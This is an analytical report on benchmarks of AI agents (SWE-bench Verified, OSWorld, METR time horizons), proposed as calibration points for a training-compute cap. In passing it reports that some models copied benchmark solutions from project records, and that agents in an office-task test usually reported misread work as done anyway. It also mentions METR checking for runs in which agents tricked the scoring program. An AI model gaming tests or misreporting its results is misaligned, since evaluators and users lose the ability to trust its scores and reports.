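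Using one scaffold for every model removes part of this problem but changes the dates. Vals AI gives each model only a command line. In its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 78.2%. Opus 4.7 was the first of Anthropic's Opus models to score above 80%, so the crossing no longer falls in November 2025. A plain scaffold does not always lower a model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in this one and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

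Developers have tested their models on different subsets of the 500 tasks. OpenAI ran o3 on the 477 that worked on its systems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. If the other 11 counted as failures, Claude 3.7's best score would fall from 70.3% to 68.8%, below the threshold. Scores are also noisy. With 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and Anthropic's 49.0% in October 2024 was five tasks short of half.

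A more serious problem with the high thresholds is that many of the remaining tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the hidden test required a function named get_annotation. The issue didn't mention that name, so an agent could fix the problem and still fail.

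Those flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved only the other tasks would score about 84%. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's runs, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Better models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers wanted, but they may also have seen the answers.

OpenAI found direct evidence that some models had seen the benchmark's tasks or fixes during training. Both the projects and their fixes are public, so they are hard to keep out of training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, including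 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some fixes or issues. Gemini 3 Flash could recite parts of one when given only the task's identification number.

This doesn't show how many points contamination adds. Still, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world ability, stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because the scores are saturated, meaning so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish models.

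These flaws make the benchmark least reliable for recent models with very high scores. An agent scoring around 50% has several hundred apparently sound tasks to succeed or fail on, and broken tests mostly lower its score. Contamination could still have brought the 2024 crossings forward, a risk OpenAI warned of when it released the benchmark. Qwen 3.8 27B's score of 86.0% is higher than an agent could get from the sound tasks alone, so it is weak evidence that a few times 10^24 FLOP is enough for useful agency.

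### Later dates from harder benchmarks

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 43.2%, without parallel attempts. On that basis, a 50% threshold would put the milestone at least six months later on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a closer replacement for SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The tasks are also larger, and Devtake, a technology news site, reports that a typical solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. Devtake lists GPT-5.4 at 59.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9% in the first half of 2026. A 50% threshold on SWE-bench Pro would come roughly a year or more after the one on SWE-bench Verified, and nobody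 has estimated well the training compute of the models that reached it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some broken tasks are too hard, and others are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

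Benchmarks built on private code avoid much of the contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. In September 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 38.8%. Agents had still not reached 50% on this benchmark almost two years after they did so on SWE-bench Verified. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and outsiders can't inspect its private code, so it would be a weak basis for a legal limit.

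### The case for using it anyway

SWE-bench Verified has practical advantages that few alternatives share. The tasks are public and the grading is automatic, so a regulator could check an old model's score by rerunning it, if the model is still available. Each result names a model, so the regulator could also look up its training compute. The SWE-bench website also compares language models using the same scaffold. Even OpenAI says that the benchmark early on gave "a strong signal of capability progress".

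Brand and Denain, who studied the benchmark for Epoch AI, consider it one of the best public tests of coding agents. Their main reservation is that it covers simple bug fixes in well-known projects. A pass means less for that reason, and also because maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. But fixing small bugs without supervision is useful work, and a milestone for the *first* useful agents shouldn't require them to do a programmer's whole job.

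The 50% threshold is the easiest of the four to defend. An agent can pass 33% by solving only the quickest tasks, and 80% is too close to the point where broken tests and memorised answers largely determine the score. The 50% threshold also gives the same calibration point, about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, under different rules. If any scaffold is allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in November 2024. If only the developer's own scaffold counts, without parallel attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell five tasks short and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in February 2025.

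## Milestone 2: operating a computer as well as a person

Most people use a computer through windows, menus and forms, so an agent that could do the same would be useful to far more people than one that fixes bugs. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this skill. It also measured how well people did on the test, which gives this milestone a natural threshold that SWE-bench lacks.

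### A task from start to finish

OSWorld has 369 tasks. Each runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. The machine has free programs such as the LibreOffice office suite. The agent gets an instruction and a screenshot. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen, and then gets a new screenshot. It can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible.

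In one task, the user wants a bookkeeping spreadsheet brought up to date from a folder of recent receipts.

1. A setup script copies the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts onto the desktop, then opens the spreadsheet.
2. The agent has to look at each receipt, read off the transaction and type it into the right cells.
3. When the agent declares the task finished, a second script fetches the spreadsheet and compares it with a correct copy, allowing for small differences.

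The second script looks only at the finished file. An agent that filled in the cells by running a short program would pass too.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the program lacks the feature the user asks for, and the agent passes these only by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%. The best agent working from plain screenshots scored only 5.8% in the original tests.

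### Where the human baseline comes from

Xie and colleagues measured the human score, 72.36%, by testing computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs. The students' median time was 112 seconds per task, though a fair number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. An office worker who used these programs every day would probably have done better, so "as well as a person" here means as well as a bright beginner.

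Faults in the test also affected the baseline. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark repaired it. Users had reported about 300 problems. Some websites had changed or started to block automated visitors, and some scripts rejected correct answers. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the script didn't allow for both reasonable ways of treating the blank line between them.

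XLANG Lab released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 but kept the human score from the original study. The students might well have scored higher on the repaired tasks, so the score models have to match is probably a little low. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions and that about 10% had changed again since. Either way, scores from before and after July 2025 are not strictly comparable.

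### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date of result | System | Score | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original, text description of the screen, 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original, screenshots only (22.0% with more steps) |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified, 50 steps |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified, 100 steps |
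| December 2025 | Agent S with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Verified, 100 steps, ten attempts |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified, 100 steps, one attempt |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified, screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified, 100 steps |

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' own list, includes the 2025 results and the Claude Fable 5 result. Its highest score is 90.2%, from a framework that can also run code.

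Part of the rise comes from looser test conditions. The original study stopped agents after 15 steps, while most later tests allowed 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Image quality also matters. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, well below the human baseline. It then reported 74.0%, just above the baseline, after changing only one setting so that the model saw screenshots at full resolution.

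Simular (2025), the company that makes Agent S, was the first to claim to have beaten the baseline, on 16 December 2025. Its margin was 0.24 percentage points, which is less than one task. Agent S is a scaffold around other companies' models, and for this result it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. With Opus 4.5 and a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. The students had one attempt, so the fairer date is February 2026, when Anthropic reported a first-attempt average of 72.7% over five runs of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 beat the baseline by a larger margin in March.

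### A product launch or human parity

Someone could also date the milestone from the first computer-use product. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. The two readings give very different calibration points.

| Reading | Date | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 3.6 × 10^25 |
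| Parity, several attempts | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 for Opus 4.5, no figure for GPT-5 |
| Parity, one attempt | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed |
| Parity, lowest crossing | April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Perhaps 3 to 7 × 10^23 |

The launch date is easy to establish, and the model has a usable compute estimate. The same model was the first to pass 50% on SWE-bench Verified, so both milestones are calibrated to it. Their agreement is therefore weak support for the compute figure.

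A launch is poor evidence of usefulness, though. A company decides when to launch and may do so to collect feedback, as Anthropic said it was doing. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording during one demonstration, losing the footage, and left a coding task in another to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agent mode in ChatGPT also worked unreliably and that few people used it.

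Parity with people is closer to what "useful" means. One customer quoted by OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73 to 79% for earlier computer-use models. OpenAI chose the quotation, but it describes actual work.

Parity is hard to use as a milestone because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed the training compute of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The nearest available figure is the informal guess for Opus 4.5, which is 6 to 14 times the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent S had nearly reached parity in October 2025, when it scored 69.9% with GPT-5 as its main model, about nine tasks short of the human baseline. If it had passed, the calibration point might have been nearer 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though that figure relies on a rough guess of GPT-5's training compute.

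Much smaller models have since passed this milestone. Yutori lists a score of 80.4% for Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French company H Company. Judging by its name, the model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, as Qwen3-Coder-Next does, so the same guess about training data gives the same estimate of 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Yutori classes Holo3 as specialised for computer use, so it may not work well as an agent on other tasks. Kimi K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 73.1% on the same date.

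### What OSWorld measures

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks in a version of the benchmark that leaves out eight tasks requiring Google Drive. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where users type commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent that writes code well but uses a mouse poorly could therefore, at least in principle, earn nearly half the marks.

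Many instructions are also ambiguous. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides, but it is unclear whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could work out the answer. About 10% of tasks have serious errors. In a car-hire task, for example, the script accepts only noon for pick-up and return, which is not in the instruction. Another 10% or so rely on live websites and may become harder or easier as the sites change.

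The tasks are also short. Most need fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. An agent that matches people on OSWorld can therefore do small, ordinary jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document, but it may still work carelessly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as on the end result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by that measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

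XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim that involves an old reimbursement website, untidy receipts, bank records and an email that arrives midway and changes what the agent should do. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The model seldom failed at clicking or typing. More often, agents forgot a constraint, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work.

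Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) took that result as evidence that agents still mostly avoid the interface, and that people would find it easier to do the work themselves. That was in July, and scores have risen quickly since. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had completed 44.3% of tasks by August, and its partial score, the share of checkpoints passed, was 77.7%. In September OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at around 40 minutes a task. That is a big advance on Opus 5 if it counts completed tasks, but slightly worse if it is a partial score.

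The criticism is now out of date, at least for everyday office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best agents scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway.

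### Why computer use came after coding

In October 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified and at most 22% of OSWorld. Agents first passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2024, and systems built on OpenAI's o3 had passed 50% on OSWorld by July 2025. Single models passed 70% without parallel attempts on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025 and on OSWorld in February 2026. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but OSWorld lagged by eight or nine months at both levels. The rest of the gap between the two milestones comes from setting the threshold at 72% on OSWorld but only 50% on SWE-bench Verified.

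Language models handle text, such as code, better than pictures, such as a computer screen. Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels so that it could put the cursor in the right place. Claude also saw the screen as a series of screenshots and could miss a notification that appeared between two of them. Xie and colleagues found that early agents failed much more often if someone moved or shrank a window.

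Training material was also scarcer. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, but few people record their clicks. XLANG Lab attributed the success of the best openly documented computer-use models mainly to large collections of such recordings, and judged the public collections too small. Reinforcement learning relies on automatic checking, which is also harder to set up for office tasks. Software projects often come with tests, but OSWorld's creators had to write their own checks. They spent about 1,800 hours on the whole benchmark, and users still found 300 problems.

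None of these obstacles is a shortage of training compute, which matters for a cap meant to cover agents in general. Even with a tenfold safety margin, a cap based on the guess at Opus 4.5's training compute might permit Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the models that made coding agents useful. Coding agents can also do much other computer work without using a mouse. Artificial Analysis found that the best models scored about two points higher on its office tasks with code tools than through the browser, at a half to a third of the cost.

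Someone who wants to exclude only *general* agents could object that a cap based on coding would ban a useful, fairly narrow tool, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed at nearly four in five desktop tasks. The objection is weaker because learning to use a computer doesn't seem to take a much larger training run. Holo3's estimated training compute is well below even the cap of 3.6 × 10^24 based on the product launch, although its developers may have relied on larger models for some of its training data.

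## Milestone 3: the length of task an agent can finish

Scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld are percentages of a fixed set of tasks, so they give little idea of how large a job an agent can take on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the size of a task in minutes and hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and reported that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed. Agents seemed to fail more because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

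An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's procedure has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. Suite 1.0, from March 2025, had 170 of them. Suite 1.1, which followed in early 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Looking up a fact online might take four minutes. A typical task of several hours is to debug a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem.
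2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts.
3. METR puts a model in a scaffold and runs it on each task, usually six to eight times. Every run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.
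4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The data for the second step have gaps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

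The curve is an S-shaped one called a logistic, and METR gives a formula for it that is easiest to read in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to families of similar tasks, so that a large family doesn't dominate the result.

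Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and at that slope the odds quadruple when a task is a quarter as long. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

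An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still finish some tasks of that length every time and others never. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on suite 1.0. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

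### When models passed each length

| Condition | First model | Released | Estimate and suite | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at 10 minutes | Probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | After GPT-4o (9 minutes on 1.0, 5 or 6 on 1.1) | About 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% at 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes on 1.1 (56 on 1.0) | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 50% at 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min on 1.1 (4 h 49 min on 1.0) | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 |
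| 50% at 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min on 1.1 | Undisclosed |
| 80% at 1 hour | Claude Opus 4.6 at the latest | February 2026 | About 1 h 10 min on 1.1 | Undisclosed |

The first row is an inference. GPT-4o fell just short of ten minutes on suite 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the next model METR tested, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a slightly later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was actually the first to reach ten minutes, the calibration point would be the same.

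Claude 3.7 Sonnet only just reaches one hour on suite 1.1. On suite 1.0, the first model to pass one hour is o3 in April 2025, at 94 minutes. When METR released version 1.1, it reported that other models' results had also changed. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. These differences come from changes to the tasks and, to a lesser extent, the software that runs them, since the models stayed the same.

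The month of the four-hour crossing is more certain. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would still leave Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes. METR later added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to suite 1.1, but both also came out in November 2025, so the date would hardly change if one of them had crossed four hours first.

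The personal blog *AGI Progress Journal* recorded METR's figures from before the correction, which were 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, below the eight-hour mark, and 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, above it. The correction lowered the Opus 4.6 figure by two and a half hours but did not change the order of the models.

### Requiring 80% instead of 50%

Few people would hand over work to an assistant who fails half the time, unless the work is easy to check. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the point at which the time horizon reaches one hour by up to a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. A forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on suite 1.0, up from a previous best of 20. The 80% horizon therefore reached one hour between August 2025 and February 2026.

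The stricter standard would raise the calibration point by an unknown amount. If training Opus 4.6 took about as much compute as the informal guess for Opus 4.5, the increase would be roughly 6- to 15-fold.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one because METR doesn't measure it separately. METR calculates both from the same two fitted numbers, so poor results at one end of the curve distort the other. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the curve can fit those failures only by flattening. This shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% one.

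METR showed how much this matters by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that would be strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Several other reasonable curves also lower recent models' 50% horizons and raise their 80% horizons. The 80% horizon may therefore have reached one hour at an earlier date than the table shows, and demanding reliability may shorten the horizon by less than the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons suggests.

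Horizons at higher success rates can't be measured in practice. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Open-weight models

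The training compute of open-weight models is better known, so their horizons would be particularly useful for finding the lowest crossing. METR tested DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, all on suite 1.0. METR's comparison of suites 1.0 and 1.1 doesn't include horizons for any of these models, and none of the 20 models in its March 2026 analysis of suite 1.1 is open-weight.

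METR's results for other models put an upper limit on DeepSeek-R1's horizon. The longest horizon METR had measured before GPT-5 was Grok 4's, at about 1 hour 50 minutes. R1, trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, was therefore below that, and no open-weight model had reached four hours by the time METR tested GPT-5. These results don't show whether R1 passed ten minutes or even an hour, which a regulator would most want to know. If it passed either, the lowest crossing for that length had fallen to about a tenth of the first crossing by January 2025, when R1 came out.

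### The longer tasks of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, suite 1.1 could no longer reliably measure the best models. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results fitted the existing trend.

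On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new material as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work that calls for judgment, on which models did less well.

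*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relies on a report by The Information for its results. According to that report, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 3.3 times the one METR reported for Opus 4.6. That is 1.7 doublings between February and September, or one about every four months, which is roughly consistent with the reported rate. However, the two horizons come from different tasks, and the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates.

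Earlier estimates of the doubling time depended heavily on the period and the tasks. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, gave the same pace in the podcast *The most important graph in AI right now*, when the horizon of the best models was one hour, up from about half an hour seven months before and a quarter of an hour seven months before that. For models since 2024 alone, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days on suite 1.0 and 89 days on suite 1.1. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

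At that pace, raising the threshold from one hour to eight (three doublings) would move the milestone back by about 11 months, close to the 12 months between the dates in the table.

### How far to trust the minutes

METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results for 26 models on 228 tasks with a spline, a flexible curve that doesn't assume a steady rate. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, which is a problem for the ten-minute threshold. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an agent than one that takes 3.

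Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. The new fit predicted the results of unseen tasks better than METR's approach on every measure Nguyen and Fithian tried. It also shifted the horizons of several models in the 2-to-15-minute range, some by enough to fall outside METR's error bars. Ten minutes is a poor milestone because passing it means little and small changes in the analysis can move a model across it.

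METR's author had already conceded that a spline would be better. METR kept the simpler curve partly because it was easier to understand and partly because there were too few tasks to fit a more elaborate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage by fitting a single curve shape to all the models together.

There is little data on longer tasks. Only 31 tasks in suite 1.1 take 8 hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally. METR's author writes of having "no idea whether Claude's 'true' time horizon is 3.5h or 6.5h" for Opus 4.5, and the lower figure would miss the four-hour threshold.

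The eight-hour crossing is the easiest to overturn, because any of three defensible changes to the analysis would make a later model the first to reach eight hours. About 15% of the tasks in suite 1.1 are public, and if METR leaves those out, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rough correction for errors in the task lengths lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes with all the tasks, and to 5 hours 20 minutes without the public ones.

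All the horizons would also shift together if METR had timed unusually fast or slow people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. On suite 1.1, an error of that size would move the four-hour crossing back to o3 in April 2025 or forward to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

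ErnestScribbler also found that horizons rise by 28 to 47% if failed human attempts count as evidence that a task takes longer. METR had left those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The measure's author generally replies to complaints about precision that it is meant to show the rate of progress over several orders of magnitude, for which a factor of two in any one horizon hardly matters. That is a fair defence of the chart, but choosing a milestone depends on knowing a particular model's horizon precisely.

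### Training on similar tasks

Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's tasks are of this kind. Horizons could therefore grow faster than agents' usefulness in ordinary work. METR's author largely accepts this. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than developers have for training, with much less money.

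The evidence is weaker for the narrower suspicion that models have trained on METR's own tasks. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, nearly all of it because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Suite 1.1 includes five of these problems, all public, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. METR's preferred explanation, that a handful of tasks can swing the result, seems likely, but that sensitivity is itself a weakness of the measure.

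*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are less precise than they look, because the METR side is extrapolated from a different index of AI capability rather than measured. But METR's own account of its tasks gives reason to expect a large gap. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and their lengths reflect how long a new hire or an outside contractor would take. An employee who knows the project would often be much faster.

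Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. When METR applied its method to computer use through screenshots, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which fits the fact that agents were late to score well on OSWorld. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and how likely a model was to complete it, and METR's researcher doesn't know why. In the other direction, Cotra points to a web browser and a C compiler that agents had written, imperfectly, by early 2026. Each would take a person weeks or months, far longer than any horizon METR had measured.

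### A working day, or the point where delegation pays

METR's chart alone can't give us a threshold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike degrees Celsius, don't have units of equal size, so nobody can say that one step on such a scale is a bigger improvement than another. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch illustrates this. Any reason for choosing one horizon over others as the start of useful agency has to come from how people work.

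Eight hours is appealing because it is a working day, but METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of a professional's job. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. Eight hours is also an odd requirement for a *first* useful agent, because programmers spend much of the day on far shorter tasks, and an agent that could take over some of those would already be useful.

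A better candidate is the point when delegating starts to save time. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to give instructions, and checking the result takes 20% as long as doing the task. If the work fails the check, the person does the task alone. Delegation then saves time on average when the chance of success, multiplied by the task's length, is greater than the time spent on instructions and checking.

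With a slope of 1, as in the earlier example, an agent with a one-hour horizon is most useful on tasks of about 74 minutes. It succeeds 45% of the time, which saves 33 minutes on average. Instructions and checking cost 20, so the net gain is 13 minutes. As the horizon gets shorter, the gain shrinks, and it disappears altogether at

break-even horizon = instruction time / (1 − √c)²

where c is the time for checking as a share of the time for doing. With these costs the break-even horizon is 16 minutes. It rises to 37 minutes if checking takes 40% as long as the task, and to 58 minutes if it takes half as long.

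The costs are invented, but they give the threshold a meaning that a round number lacks. They also show that 50% reliability can be enough, or more than enough, when mistakes are easy to find. For software work that is fairly easy to check, a break-even horizon between 15 minutes and an hour would exclude GPT-4o and include Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would put the first crossing between June 2024 and February 2025, at about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One hour is the safer threshold because the shorter horizons in that range lie in the flat stretch, where horizons are hardest to tell apart.

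Some work has no such line. A METR author notes that tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot may need a success rate of 98% or more before anyone should automate them, and no existing task suite can measure a horizon at that level. To know how much time delegation really takes, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for agents and checking or repairing the results.

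## Milestone 4: work that people accept

An agent's work is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. That person might be a programmer who hands over a task, a maintainer who decides what goes into a project, a client who pays a freelancer or a manager who signs off an employee's report, and their standards are very different. Agents have probably met the programmer's standard but are still well short of the manager's.

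### Saving a programmer's time

The most modest standard is that AI saves its user time, after counting the time spent writing prompts, waiting and fixing the output. METR first tested this in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. They described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

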